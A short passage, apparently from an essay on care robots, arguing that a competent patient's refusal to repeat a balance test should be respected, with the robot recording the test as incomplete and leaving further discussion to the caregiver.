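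Some refusals shouldn't be open to mediation. If a patient who understands the situation doesn't want to repeat a balance test, the caregiver's reasons may justify asking once more, but they can't justify making the patient do it. The robot should record that the test is incomplete and let the caregiver talk to the patient.
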